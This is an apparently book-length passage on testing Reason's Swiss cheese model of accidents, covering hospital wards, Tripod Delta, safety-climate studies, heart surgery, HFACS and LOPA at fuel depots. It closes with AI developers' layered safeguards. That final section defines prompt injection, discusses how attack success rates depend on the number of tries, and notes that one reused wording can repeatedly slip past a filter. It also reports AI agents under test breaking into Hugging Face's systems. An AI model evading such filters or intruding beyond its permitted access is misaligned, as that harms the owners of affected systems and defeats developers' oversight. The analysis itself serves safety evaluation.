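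The general claim about latent conditions could have a similar role if people used it to produce more specific claims. Watkins explained how with another example. "Everybody has a mother" has the same form as "everybody has a soul-mate", but nobody has said how to look for a soul-mate. The claim about mothers becomes testable if you add that an umbilical cord once joined each person to his mother. You then know how to look for the mother, and you could discover someone who began life in a test tube and was never joined to anyone.

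A claim about a latent condition can be tested if it states how the condition affects the defenses. A hospital might claim that on wards with two or more vacant posts, nurses skip the second check at least twice as often as on fully staffed wards. If auditors watched 1,000 injections on each kind of ward and nurses skipped 30 checks on both, the hospital would have good reason to give up the claim. It could still believe that some other latent condition caused its accidents.

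People can still explain away a bad result when the claim is specific. Watkins quotes the physicist Pierre Duhem, who pointed out that a failed prediction shows at least one of the assumptions behind it is wrong, but not which one. The hospital could say that nurses behaved better because the auditors were watching, or that three vacant posts would have been a fairer threshold than two. These objections might be good, and the hospital can make them more credible by testing them in a new audit, with the threshold and method written down beforehand. If it changes the threshold after each disappointing audit, its specific claim becomes as hard to refute as the general one.

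It is less clear how to judge the general claim when specific ones keep failing. Watkins (1958), in *Confirmable and Influential Metaphysics*, thought that claims of this kind had no single test, and that assessing them was more like judging a man's character than the legality of his acts. By that standard, one failed audit is not a good reason to abandon the Swiss cheese model. But if hospitals tested staffing, packaging, training and supervision in this way and none affected the checks or the number of accidents, spending much more money on the search for latent conditions would be hard to justify.

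## Do latent conditions measured in advance predict accidents?

Reason's first hypothesis was that the more latent conditions a system has, the more likely an accident is. His fifth was that people can find these conditions before an accident happens. To test either one, researchers have to measure the conditions first and then see whether accidents follow.

### What a fair test needs

Suppose a health service wants to know whether look-alike ampoules make serious drug accidents more likely. It would first write down what counts as look-alike, and inspectors would then check the cupboards on every ward in the study. A year later, separate reviewers would decide which events since the inspection counted as serious drug accidents. They wouldn't see the inspectors' findings, because a reviewer who knew that a ward had look-alike ampoules might be more likely to count a doubtful case as a serious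 accident.

The wards also have to differ from one another, because comparing them can't reveal anything about a condition they all share. The study has to include wards where nothing goes wrong, because they supply the base rate.

Serious accidents are rare, so a test like this needs a large sample. If the yearly risk is 1 percent on wards without look-alike ampoules and 2 percent on wards with them, the health service would need about 2,300 wards of each kind to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference within a year. Researchers usually count something more common instead, such as minor injuries or mistakes caught in time. But their results apply to serious accidents only if the same conditions lead to both.

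People also act on what inspectors tell them. If managers separate the ampoules as soon as the inspector leaves, the wards with the worst scores may have no more accidents than the others, and a good inspection will look useless. One solution is to give half of the wards, chosen at random, their scores immediately and make the rest wait a year. Comparing the two halves would show whether inspections prevent accidents, and the wards that waited would show whether the scores predict them. Inspectors would still have to report serious dangers at once, because withholding them would be hard to justify.

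### Tripod Delta

In the 1980s and 1990s, the oil company Shell funded research into the causes of accidents, working closely with the universities of Leiden and Manchester. Reason was one of the researchers. They initially wanted a tool that would find the underlying causes of accidents before any accident happened. This work led to Tripod Delta, probably the best-known attempt to measure latent conditions in advance.

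Tripod Delta sorts latent conditions into eleven General Failure Types. The table gives an invented example of each from a hospital ward.

| General Failure Type | Example on a ward |
|---|---|
| Hardware | The infusion pumps are old and unreliable |
| Design | Two drugs come in nearly identical ampoules |
| Maintenance management | Nobody has a schedule for servicing the pumps |
| Procedures | The written instructions for injections are out of date |
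| Error-enforcing conditions | Night nurses are tired and rushed |
| Housekeeping | Empty boxes clutter the drug cupboard |
| Incompatible goals | Managers praise speed more than careful checks |
| Communication | Nobody tells the nurses about new packaging |
| Organization | It is unclear who is responsible for storing drugs |
| Training | New nurses never learn how to do the second check |
| Defenses | The ward keeps no antidote for a dangerous drug |

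Only the last type covers the defenses themselves. The other ten cover conditions that weaken defenses or make errors more likely, so on this point Tripod Delta is closer to Reason's 1990 diagram than to his 2000 diagram.

People who know the work well write yes-or-no questions, each about a sign of one failure type. For design, they might ask whether any two drugs in the cupboard come in ampoules of the same size and color. A computer program selects a set of these questions for each type, and staff at the site answer them. The program then turns the unfavorable answers into a chart with one bar for each of the eleven types, called the site's Failure State Profile. Managers are supposed to work on the two or three types that look worst and repeat the exercise later to see whether those types have improved.

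Tripod Delta measures how many of the sampled questions get a bad answer, so nobody has to decide whether a shortage on 40 wards is one latent condition or 40. This avoids one of the complaints about counting latent conditions. A company can compare two sites if both are assessed with the same kind of questions.

The bars are less precise than they look, however. If 12 out of 20 design questions get a bad answer, the result is 60 percent, but another 20 questions from a large bank could easily give anything from about 40 to 80 percent. Some questions are also stricter than others, so a tall bar for housekeeping may only mean that the housekeeping questions were strict, unless it is also taller than the housekeeping bars at similar sites.

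In the early 1990s, the developers presented work at an industry conference in The Hague on whether the profiles were valid on North Sea gas platforms. "Valid" can mean that a profile matches what experienced staff already think is wrong with a platform, or that it matches the causes in the platform's past accident reports. Either match would be encouraging, but staff and investigators who think in terms of the same eleven types could agree with the profile and still be wrong about what causes accidents.

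To test Reason's hypotheses, a company would have to check whether platforms with worse Tripod Delta profiles go on to have more accidents. This is possible because Tripod Delta scores conditions without using the accident record. The company would need records from a great many platforms, for the same reason that the health service needs thousands of wards. A profile on its own is no evidence that profiles predict accidents.

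Reason's group at Manchester also worked on two related methods. In REVIEW, for British Rail, railway staff rated how much trouble factors such as tools, rostering and supervision caused them. In MESH (Managing Engineering Safety Health), for British Airways' maintenance engineers, mechanics answered questions about local problems such as fatigue and missing parts, and managers answered questions, less often, about organizational problems such as planning.

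Ratings like these are quick to collect, and managers can follow them from month to month. But a bad rating for missing parts may mean that the storeroom is empty or that the mechanic is having a bad week. He will also know about any recent accident in the hangar, which could affect his answer. An inspector who counts the parts on the shelves avoids both problems, although she may not know which parts the mechanics need most.

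### Does a bad safety climate lead to more injuries?

Researchers have published far more about safety climate, another kind of staff rating. Cooper and Phillips (2004), in *Exploratory analysis of the safety climate and safety behavior relationship*, describe it as how far employees believe their organization truly gives priority to safety. They report that researchers had struggled for 25 years to find evidence linking it to safety performance, although people saw safety climate as a possible early warning of failures in a safety system.

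In *Workplace Safety*, a later meta-analysis, Christian, Bradley and colleagues (2009) pooled the results of many studies. They found that how safely people behaved was most closely related to their knowledge and motivation, followed closely by safety climate. They also linked climate to injuries, but did not separate studies that counted injuries after the survey from those that counted them before it.

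It matters whether latent conditions are measured before or after an accident. A nurse who hurt her back last month may say in a survey that her managers don't care about safety. Her low rating is associated with her injury but didn't predict it, because the injury came first.

Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010), in *Safety Climate and Injuries*, separated the two kinds of study. They found 11 results in which researchers had measured the climate of a group, such as a team or a work site, and then counted its injuries. The average correlation was −0.24, which means that groups with a better climate tended to have fewer injuries afterward. In ten other results, researchers had compared a group's climate with its earlier injuries. The correlation there was −0.29. So past injuries predicted climate slightly better than climate predicted future injuries, although Beus and colleagues call the difference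 very small. (An earlier meta-analysis by Clarke had found the opposite order, but it mixed surveys of groups with surveys of individuals.)

A correlation of −0.24 is modest. Statistically, differences in climate account for about 6 percent of the variation in injuries. The true correlation also seems to vary a lot between settings. Beus and colleagues estimate that it could be anywhere from −0.65, a strong link, to 0.18, which would mean that groups with a better climate had slightly more injuries.

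They also looked at separate parts of safety climate. The table shows how well each one predicted later injuries.

| What workers rated | Correlation with later injuries | Number of results |
|---|---|---|
| Management's commitment to safety | −0.30 | 10 |
| Reporting of safety problems | −0.30 | 3 |
| Management's safety practices | −0.09 | 6 |
| Safety behavior | −0.07 | 2 |
| Safety procedures | 0.19 | 4 |
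| Communication about safety | 0.19 | 4 |

Management's commitment is the only factor with a reasonable number of results that point the same way. Better ratings for procedures and communication went with more injuries, but the margins of error are wide and include zero. Procedures and communication are both General Failure Types in Tripod Delta, and these results give no reason to think that a poor rating for either predicts injuries.

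Even the result for group climate as a whole doesn't show that a poor climate causes injuries. A workplace with dangerous machines may have had many injuries last year, which made its workers pessimistic about safety, and it will probably have many next year because the machines are still there. The workers' opinions would then predict injuries even if those opinions had no effect on safety. Last year's injury count might predict them just as well, without any new data collection. A stronger test would be whether adding climate improves a forecast that already uses past injuries.

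Underreporting could have the opposite effect. Beus and colleagues cite an audit suggesting that up to two thirds of workplace injuries in the US go unreported, partly because employees fear punishment. If workers hide more injuries where the safety climate is bad, those workplaces will look safer than they are, and climate will appear to predict injuries less well than it does.

Climate also predicted injuries less well when researchers counted them over a longer period. The length of the period accounted for 39 percent of the variation among the 11 results, even though the periods averaged only about nine months. This is a problem for using climate to measure latent conditions, which Reason thought could lie dormant for years. The climate itself may have changed during the period, since a hospital's nurses could lose faith in their managers in a few weeks while the ampoules in the cupboard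 stay the same.

Beus and colleagues define safety climate as what employees perceive, and employees can miss a latent condition. Nurses, for example, may have great confidence in their managers and never notice that two drugs look alike. This is the main reason to treat safety climate as related to latent conditions rather than as a measure of them.

Injuries are also an imperfect outcome to measure, because most of the 11 results included minor ones, and some studies in this field count slips and trips. Only two results were limited to the more serious injuries that US employers have to record, and the correlation for those was −0.08. Two results are too few to show that climate predicts serious injuries less well than minor ones, and far too few to support the idea that a survey of workers can warn of a disaster.

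### Small failures in heart surgery

De Leval and colleagues (2000), in *Human factors and cardiac surgery*, came closer to the kind of accident Reason had in mind. They studied 243 arterial switch operations by 21 surgeons. In this operation, usually on a newborn, the surgeon swaps two large arteries that are attached to the wrong sides of the heart. The surgical teams filled in questionnaires about their own work, but these were no help. A human factors researcher also watched each operation and wrote a report on it.

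The team then listed the human failures described in the reports. They counted failures that could have killed the baby as major events, and failures they would not have expected to do serious harm on their own as minor events. Because some babies were at greater risk from the start, the team first calculated how much of the outcome depended on the individual baby and then looked at what the failures added.

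Sixteen babies (6.6 percent) died, and 24.3 percent of the operations involved either a death or a near miss. Major events were closely related to both deaths and near misses, as expected. More surprisingly, so was the total number of minor events.

De Leval and colleagues could compare unsuccessful operations with successful ones, which observers of only successful operations could not do. They found that the number of small failures helped to distinguish the two groups.

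It is less clear that the minor events caused the deaths. When an operation goes badly, it often takes longer and the team has more to do, so more small failures can happen. Adjusting for the baby's condition before surgery doesn't remove this problem, because the trouble may start during the operation. Researchers could get a better answer by counting only the minor events in the first half hour, or those before the first major event.

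De Leval and colleagues also found that the risk of death fell sharply when the team compensated appropriately for a major event. This fits the idea that a good defense can stop a hazard that has already passed several others. But someone had to judge whether the response was appropriate, and knowing that the baby survived makes it easy to approve. A reviewer could avoid this by reading each report only to the end of the team's response.

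Reason would class most of what the observer saw as active failures. A minor event could also result from a latent condition, as when a pump breaks down because nobody services it, but the study didn't set out to measure the hospital's maintenance. Still, the study suggests a practical way to test latent conditions. Researchers could score the staffing, equipment and training at many heart surgery units and then count the minor events in their operating rooms. Minor events are so common that a few dozen operations at each unit would give a reasonable estimate of its rate. If the units with more latent conditions had no more minor events than the others, that would be some evidence against Reason's first hypothesis.

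### Are links between accident codes a test of the model?

Li and Harris (2006), in *Pilot error and its relationship with higher organizational levels*, tried to test Reason's model using records of past accidents. They applied HFACS to 523 accidents in Taiwan's air force between 1978 and 2002 and looked for relationships between its levels. Pilots' errors were related to the preconditions for unsafe acts, one level up, and also to poor supervision and organizational influences. Li and Harris concluded that poor decisions at the top had damaged supervision, which had created the preconditions for unsafe acts and so led to accidents. They took this as support for Reason's claim that latent conditions promote active failures.

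Their data cover only accidents, so they can't show whether any of these conditions made an accident more likely. For example, an air force might have 100 accidents in 100,000 flights. Investigators find poor supervision in 50 of the accidents, and in 40 of those 50 a pilot broke a rule. In the 50 accidents with good supervision, only 20 involved a broken rule. Poor supervision and broken rules are clearly related in these reports. But to work out how dangerous poor supervision is, we would also need to know how many of the 100,000 flights took place under it.

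| Flights with poor supervision | Risk of an accident on those flights | Risk on flights with good supervision | Poor supervision appears to make flying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.50% | 0.056% | Nine times as dangerous |
| 50,000 | 0.10% | 0.10% | No more dangerous |
| 80,000 | 0.063% | 0.25% | Four times as safe |

The accident reports are exactly the same in every row. Nobody could tell from them which row was true, however many accidents they contained.

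The reports can't show that poor supervision leads pilots to break rules, either. The two could be unrelated, each occurring on one flight in ten, but especially dangerous in combination. A million flights might then produce 40 accidents with both, 20 with poor supervision alone, 20 with a broken rule alone and 40 with neither. Pilots would have broken a rule in two thirds of the accidents with poor supervision and in one third of the others, even though, over all the flights, they broke rules equally often under good and poor supervision. This result might fit Reason's model, which is about dangerous combinations, but it wouldn't mean that latent conditions promote active failures.

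Links between the levels could also come from how people write and code reports. Li and Harris, in *Identifying Training Deficiencies in Military Pilots by Applying the Human Factors Analysis*, counted 1,762 human errors in the same 523 accidents, between three and four per accident. HFACS has many more categories than that, so most must have been blank in a typical case. A blank may mean that supervision was good, or that an investigator in 1978 never asked about it. Thorough inquiries tend to find problems at more levels than hasty ones do, which would make the levels look related even if they weren't. Under an HFACS rule, investigators who find a routine violation should also look for a fault in supervision, which would have the same effect.

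Li and Harris's results are some evidence that latent conditions promote active failures, since we would then expect links like these, and the data might have shown none. But thorough inquiries, dangerous combinations and the coding rule would each produce such links too, so the results are weak evidence for Reason's explanation over the others.

Repeating the analysis on new accidents doesn't solve this problem. Researchers have reported similar links in 41 civil aviation accidents in Taiwan and in 135 event reports from Chinese nuclear plants. The nuclear researchers used a more elaborate statistical method that draws paths from one level to the next, but the direction of those paths comes mainly from the theory they started with.

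The word "predict" can also mislead in this literature. Chi and Li (2013) studied 83 helicopter accidents in Taiwan and compared the predictive power of categories at different levels. Every flight in their data ended in an accident, so the study could not show whether the categories predict accidents. At most, it could show whether they predict what else investigators find after one.

The missing information could be collected. Airlines already put observers in the cockpit on ordinary flights, and an air force could similarly send assessors to every squadron at the start of the year to score its supervision on a fixed scale. If pilots in the worst-supervised squadrons then broke many more rules than the rest, that would support Li and Harris's explanation, but if they broke no more, the explanation would probably be wrong.

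### Which of Reason's hypotheses have support?

The first hypothesis has some indirect support. In heart surgery, small failures seem to add up much as Reason expected latent conditions to, and groups that rate their managers' commitment to safety poorly have somewhat more injuries afterward. But these findings don't establish that a hospital with more latent conditions has more accidents, because nobody in these studies counted the latent conditions.

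Li and Harris's work doesn't test the fourth hypothesis, that people higher in the hierarchy have more potential to create latent conditions, because accident codes don't contain the necessary comparison between individual managers. The second and third hypotheses are about how complex a system is and how good its defenses are. De Leval and colleagues showed that recovery matters when something goes wrong, but neither they nor the climate researchers compared simple systems with complex ones.

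Tripod Delta could test the fifth hypothesis more directly than the others. A company could keep each site's profile sealed until investigators had identified the type that contributed most to an accident, and then check whether that type was among the profile's three worst. It would be among them 27 percent of the time by chance.

However, beating 27 percent would not be enough to make the profiles useful for prediction, because investigators may blame some types much more often than others. If they chose procedures in 40 percent of accidents, someone who had never visited any of the sites could be right at least 40 percent of the time by always naming procedures and any two other types. The profiles would have to do better than that.

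## How do process engineers make layered defense checkable?

Safety climate surveys and Tripod Delta profiles rate the conditions behind an organization's defenses. Engineers at chemical plants, refineries and fuel depots often put numbers on the defenses themselves. In Layer of Protection Analysis (LOPA), they estimate how often a particular accident would happen given the plant's existing layers, and compare that estimate with a limit the company chose beforehand.

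Dow and several other companies developed LOPA in the 1990s. The Center for Chemical Process Safety, part of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, published a book about it in 2001. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) describes it in an annex to IEC 61511, its standard for automatic safety systems in the process industries.

### One accident at a time

Suppose ships deliver gasoline to a depot, where an operator watches a gauge and stops the flow when the tank is full. Engineers want to know how often a stuck gauge will lead to an overflow and a fatal explosion. For simplicity, assume that every overflow causes such an explosion.

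| Step | At the depot | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Name the scenario | The tank overflows and someone dies in the explosion | |
| Estimate the frequency of the initiating event | The gauge sticks and reads low | 0.1 a year |
| Estimate each layer's probability of failure on demand | A separate alarm sounds and a second operator closes a valve | 0.1 |
| | An automatic trip shuts a different valve | 0.01 |
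| Multiply | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 | 0.0001 a year |
| Compare with the limit | The company tolerates 0.0001 a year | Just met |

The gauge sticks once in ten years. The alarm and the second operator together miss one in ten of those cases, and the trip fails in one in a hundred of the cases they miss, which leaves one explosion in 10,000 years. If the company tolerated only one in 100,000 years, the depot would need another layer that fails no more than one time in ten. The company has to set the limit first, because engineers who chose it after seeing the result could make any depot pass.

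In this method, a hole is a probability of failure, so test results can count against it. Suppose the engineers estimate that probability as 0.01 for a trip, then simulate a high level 100 times, and the trip fails five times. If 0.01 were correct, five or more failures would occur in only about one in 300 such sets of tests, so the engineers should doubt the estimate.

They can't test the final figure in the same way. A depot with an explosion risk of 0.0001 a year has a 99.7 percent chance of going 30 years without an explosion, and a depot ten times as dangerous still has a 97 percent chance, so a good safety record hardly distinguishes them. The case for the final figure therefore depends on the separate estimates and on whether it was right to multiply them.

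### What counts as a layer?

An annex to IEC 61511 gives four tests, which Chambers and Pearson (2011), in *A Discussion of Some Common Pitfalls*, quote in a paper on fuel depots. A layer has to be:

- specific, meaning that its designers intended it to prevent or limit one particular hazardous event;
- independent, so that no common cause could disable it along with another layer;
- dependable, so that people can count on it to do its job despite both random faults and mistakes in its design;
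- auditable, so that people can check regularly that it still works.

A layer also has to be independent of the initiating event. If that event is a stuck gauge, an alarm that relies on the same gauge won't sound, so it doesn't count as a layer.

This rule settles whether the first nurse's own care is one of the layers on the hospital ward, a question Reason's article left open. If the scenario starts with her picking up the wrong ampoule, her care has already failed and can't count as a defense against that slip. The second nurse's check might still count, but the hospital would need a better way to audit it than looking at signatures.

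The AIChE's longer list of seven core attributes includes access security, which covers who can switch off or alter a layer, and management of change, which means reviewing the layer when something at the plant changes.

*Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, published in 2009 by Britain's Process Safety Leadership Group of fuel industry representatives and regulators, requires a complete layer to have a way to detect the danger, a way to decide what to do, and a way to do it in time. A high-level alarm only detects the danger, so the layer also includes the operator who hears it and the valve he closes. The layer's probability of failure has to cover all three.

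The guidance also limits how much credit a company can claim for an ordinary control system, meaning one not designed and managed to the IEC standard. The company must assume that the system fails dangerously at least once in about 11 years, even if the site's own records look better. If it also counts the system's alarms as a layer, it must assume that they fail at least one time in ten. The limit on the system's failure rate makes the method less accurate for a site with an excellent control system, but it prevents a company from claiming near perfection based on a few lucky years.

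### When layers fail together

Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if the layers fail independently. Suppose the depot replaces its automatic trip with two identical units, each failing on one demand in ten. If they were independent, both would fail on one demand in 100, and the pair would be as reliable as the old trip. But the same technician calibrates both units and the same dirt can clog them, so they may fail together more often than that.

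Engineers often allow for this with the beta-factor model, which divides each unit's failures into those it has alone and those that disable both units at once. Beta is the shared fraction. If it is one tenth:

shared failures: 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01

each unit's other failures: 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09

chance that both fail: 0.01 + 0.09² = 0.0181

The pair fails almost twice as often as calculated by multiplication. This raises the depot's risk from 0.0001 to 0.000181 a year, which is over the limit.

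Shared failures matter even more when the units are good. The table keeps beta at one tenth.

| Chance that each unit fails | Both fail, if independent | Both fail, if a tenth of failures are shared | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.0181 | 1.8 |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.00108 | 11 |
| 0.001 | 0.000001 | 0.000101 | 101 |

With a third identical unit that also fails on 0.1 of demands, all three would fail together on 0.0107 of demands, compared with 0.001 if they failed independently. Adding more copies could not bring the figure below 0.01. A different kind of device, which dirt doesn't clog and another technician maintains, might do much better.

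Beta is hard to estimate. IEC (2003) requires an assessment of whether common-cause failures are rare enough compared with what the layers are supposed to achieve. Assessors have to consider how different the layers are, how far apart they are, and whether, for example, the plugging that blocks a relief valve could also block the sensors. But the assessment "may be qualitative or quantitative", so a company can comply by arguing that common-cause failures are unlikely, without giving a number that a test could contradict.

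The simplest form of layer of protection analysis (LOPA) in the British guidance counts two proposed layers as one if they share a sensor, a valve or an operator. An inspector can check this from the plant's drawings and staff list, but those records won't show whether the same technician miscalibrated two separate sensors.

### What reviewers found in real analyses

In December 2005, a gasoline tank at the Buncefield depot in England overflowed for about 26 minutes before the vapor exploded. A task group of companies and regulators then recommended layer of protection analysis (LOPA) for deciding how reliable a depot's overfill protection needed to be.

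*A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) examined 15 of the analyses that followed, seven of them in detail, for the Health and Safety Executive, the British regulator. It found that all 15 used figures from the tables in IEC 61511 without enough justification. None explained how the analysts had identified the initiating events, and only one tested how sensitive its conclusions were to the assumptions. Many did not show that the layers were independent, and often the same level sensor or controller seemed to serve more than one layer.

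Two companies' estimates of the same error differed by a factor of 48. Before a delivery, an operator works out how much free space the tank has. Company A used the standard's figure of 0.001 for the chance of an error in this calculation. Company B used a systematic method for estimating human error, accounted for conditions at its own site, and got 0.048, which the reviewers thought was reasonable. Company A multiplied its 0.001 by another 0.001, for a mistake in measuring the level beforehand, and so assumed that both errors would occur in one delivery in a million. It concluded that its existing layers were sufficient, but the reviewers thought its frequencies were too low.

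Company G counted the alarms on its tank gauge as a layer, although failure of the gauge was one of its initiating events. It also multiplied the accident's estimated frequency by 0.2 for staff training and by 0.5 for the site's fire alarm and emergency procedures, which together made the accident look ten times as rare. The reviewers said that neither factor belonged in the calculation.

Analysts also counted the same facts twice. In several cases, they used the small number of people on site to argue that nobody was likely to be near the explosion, and again to argue that an explosion was unlikely to kill anyone. In the second step, the analyst should assume that somebody is there. Having few people around also makes it less likely that anyone will notice the overflow.

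These mistakes did not always lead to bad decisions. Eleven of the 15 analyses recommended new or better protection, usually a system that closes the inlet valve automatically. The reviewers worked only from the documents, without knowing the sites, and accepted that some of their criticisms might be wrong. The review also doesn't show how much two teams would disagree about the same tank. Some of the variation between analyses came from real differences in the sites' fuels, equipment and numbers of deliveries. Measuring how much came from the teams would require several teams to analyze the same tank, much as Ergai gave her coders the same statements.

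The Leadership Group's guidance was partly a response to this review, and depots then submitted new analyses. Chambers and Pearson found that some had better evidence, but many of the old problems remained. Some analysts still counted an alarm that depended on the failed gauge. Others described an alarm without mentioning who would respond or how they would stop the flow. One engineer said his company had always used its figures for human error, but he did not know where they came from.

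In one case, a second operator measured the tank's level to confirm the first operator's reading. The analysts gave each operator a 0.001 chance of error and multiplied the two figures, again getting one in a million. Chambers and Pearson objected that people working together at the same site are unlikely to make mistakes independently. According to the British guidance, a second person's check may not reduce the chance of error much, or at all. The same problem applies to the ward's second nurse, who may trust her colleague and is working the same understaffed shift.

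Chambers and Pearson rarely say how many analyses had each problem, so readers cannot tell how much the guidance helped. Colin Chambers was the lead author of both reviews and sat on the committee that wrote the LOPA guidance. Another reviewer might have been more lenient or noticed different errors.

### Adding up the causes

A later paper, *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach* (Chambers, 2020), describes another error that Chambers had seen many times. Some analysts consider only one initiating event, or consider several separately and design for the worst one. But a tank can overflow for many reasons, and the company's limit should cover all of them together.

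His example is an invented gasoline tank that ships fill 50 times a year. It has three layers, each with a 0.1 chance of failure: an alarm on the gauge, regular checks by an operator in the field, and an automatic trip. The results also depend on the chance of calm weather, which lets a large vapor cloud form, and the chance that the cloud ignites late enough to explode. The limit is 0.1 explosions per million years.

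| Initiating event | How often it happens | Explosions per million years |
|---|---|---|
| The gauge sticks or reads low | 0.1 a year | 3.3 |
| Someone opens the valves to the wrong tank | 0.25 a year | 6.0 |
| Someone miscalculates the free space | 0.25 a year | 6.0 |
| The ship sends too much | 0.25 a year | 6.0 |
| The tank's inlet valve fails to close | 0.02 a year | 0.7 |
| All five | | 21.9 |

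For the gauge and the valve, Chambers counts only the 13.7 percent of the year when the tank is filling and gives no credit for the gauge's alarm.

Analysts who looked only at the worst single cause would ask for an extra safeguard that fails at most once in 60 demands. To keep all five causes together within the limit, the safeguard can fail at most about once in 220 demands. A company that installed the weaker safeguard would have more than three times as many explosions as it had decided to tolerate, even if all the numbers on its worksheets were correct.

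The layers in Chambers's own example may not be independent. When the operator in the field finds that the level is too high, he stops the flow by setting off the trip, which is also the third layer. If the trip's valve is stuck, both layers fail. Suppose each layer fails on 10 percent of demands, and a stuck valve causes half of those failures. Both layers would then fail together on about 5.3 percent of demands, instead of the 1 percent assumed in the worksheet. The operator's check would still help when the trip's sensor failed, but under the strict rule it would not count as a separate layer.

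### Where did the management go?

LOPA can give definite answers partly because it leaves out most of what Reason called latent conditions. Its layers are close to the slices in his 2000 drawing, but it doesn't count a company's culture, budget or training as layers. Company G gave credit for training, for example, but training is not specific to one scenario, and nobody can test whether it works on demand. Any benefit from training should appear in how reliably operators respond to an alarm.

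However, a published figure for operators' reliability may come from a site with good training. Chambers and Pearson point out that using data from any site assumes good management. The Leadership Group's guidance therefore asks companies to audit their management systems as well as their equipment. An audit can find an overdue inspection or a missing training record, but companies have no standard way to turn these findings into a new probability for each layer.

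Poor management can also make layers fail together even when they share no parts. Suppose a depot maintains its equipment well in three years out of four. In a good year, each of two alarms fails on 5 percent of demands. In a bad year, the depot postpones maintenance and each fails on 25 percent. Within any one year, the alarms fail independently. On average:

each alarm fails: 0.75 × 0.05 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.1

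both fail: 0.75 × 0.05² + 0.25 × 0.25² = 0.0175

Each alarm is exactly as reliable as the worksheet assumes, but both fail together on 1.75 percent of demands instead of 1 percent. This is almost as bad as the 1.81 percent for the identical units, although no single fault disables both alarms. Someone who tested each alarm separately for several years would find no error in the worksheet's figure for either one.

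Poor maintenance in this example is a latent condition with a measurable effect: it makes several layers less reliable in the same year. Engineers could detect that effect by simulating a high level and recording whether both alarms respond. They would need roughly 1,300 tests to distinguish, with reasonable confidence, a 1.75 percent chance that both alarms fail from a 1 percent chance. A depot that tested once a month would take more than a century. Britain had about 50 sites with tanks like Buncefield's when Chambers and Pearson wrote, and if they all tested monthly and pooled their results, they could finish in a little over two years. They would have to keep testing in years when they postponed maintenance, even though they would be most tempted to postpone the tests then.

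## How precisely do AI developers state their layered defenses?

AI developers also combine safeguards they know are imperfect. A company might train a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests, filter what users type and what the chatbot answers, and close the accounts of people who keep trying to get around the filters. Developers often call this defense in depth, and some writers draw it as slices of Swiss cheese. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) complains that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". This describes much of the writing on AI fairly well, though process engineers do give each layer a probability of failure.

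### What counts as a layer?

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written for governments, uses "defense in depth" most broadly. It describes a combination of technical, organizational and societal measures, and illustrates it with a Swiss cheese diagram. Its examples include controls on the reagents needed for a biological attack. In its discussion of technical safeguards, the example of defense in depth is a model trained to be safe, with filters on its inputs and outputs and monitors for harmful content. This second example omits reagent controls, which may be the only safeguard mentioned that nobody can get past by rewording a request.

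Earlier editions vary too. The January edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) used the phrase "Swiss cheese model of defence in depth" and included controls outside the AI model. The Second Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), published in November, grouped safeguards by stage: training, deployment, and monitoring after deployment.

Researchers and companies use the term more narrowly. In *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), the layers are two ways of training a single model. In *From Alignment to Access Control* (Baracaldo, 2026), they are safeguards at different places in an application, and a single model always counts as one layer. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), which concerns AI that predicts how its surroundings will respond, sorts safeguards by function, such as preventing, detecting or recovering from a danger. It also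 requires an alarm to trigger something with the authority to act in time, much as a fuel depot's alarm needs an operator and a valve.

OpenAI wrote in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) that every security objective needs several overlapping, independent controls for prevention, detection and mitigation. It wrote the report after AI agents it was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

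| Source | What can be a layer | What counts as its failure |
|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues, on managing risk | A training method, filter, monitor, organizational practice or law | No general definition |
| Bengio and colleagues, on technical safeguards | A training method, filter or monitor | Harmful behavior gets through; for one kind of attack, success within ten attempts |
| O'Brien and colleagues | A training method | After an attack, the model can answer questions about dangerous biology |
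| Baracaldo | A filter, monitor or access control; all the training of one model counts as one layer | The system breaks a stated policy |
| *Towards Safe World Models* | Any mechanism with a safety function | It depends on the function, for example an alarm that brings no action in time |
| OpenAI, on security | A control that prevents, detects or limits an intrusion | An attacker gets around it |

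The leading developers also publish frameworks for managing the most serious risks. According to Bengio and colleagues' summary, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each define levels of dangerous capability and attach safeguards to them. Anthropic, for example, requires stricter deployment and security standards once a model substantially increases the risk of catastrophic misuse. These levels describe what a model can do, not how often a safeguard may fail. Similarly, a fuel depot might require better protection for gasoline than for diesel without stating how many overflows it would tolerate.

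### What does it mean for a layer to fail?

Bengio and colleagues define defense in depth as multiple independent and overlapping layers, arranged so that if one fails, others will still be effective. Taken literally, this definition means that defense in depth can never fail. If every safeguard missed the same attack, they were not independent, so the developer never had defense in depth. The same problem arises when an investigator defines a hole as whatever let the hazard through. A better definition would be several safeguards against the same hazard, with their independence treated as a claim to test.

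A failure rate also needs a definition of a single test. Bengio and colleagues show developers' own results for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system reads, such as a web page. The figures give the share of attacks that succeeded within ten attempts. If each attempt had a 5 percent chance of success and the attempts were independent, ten of them would succeed 40 percent of the time:

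1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40

Two companies with equally good safeguards could correctly report attack success rates of 5 percent and 40 percent if they gave the attacker different numbers of tries. A reader would need to know how many tries each company allowed to compare the rates.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) argues that safety science has moved beyond the Swiss cheese model, "in which failure is assumed to be random". That description fits the NHS Wales guide but not Reason's own view. But it is a good objection to anyone who treats an AI filter's average error rate as the chance that an attacker will get through. Suppose a filter misses 1 percent of the dangerous requests in a test. An attacker who finds one wording that works can reuse it a thousand times, and the filter may miss it every time.

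Kroll and colleagues also point out that an accident can happen when every component works as designed. They consider good test results for a model or a filter necessary but not enough to show that the whole system is safe. They want developers to pay more attention to organizational hazards, including constant rushing, weak internal controls and cultures that discourage people from reporting bad news.

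But they write that these preconditions of disaster "exist widely" in the information technology sector. If so, finding them at one company would be weak evidence that it was more dangerous than its competitors, just as finding rushed nurses on a ward was weak evidence that the ward was unusually dangerous.

### One layer or several?

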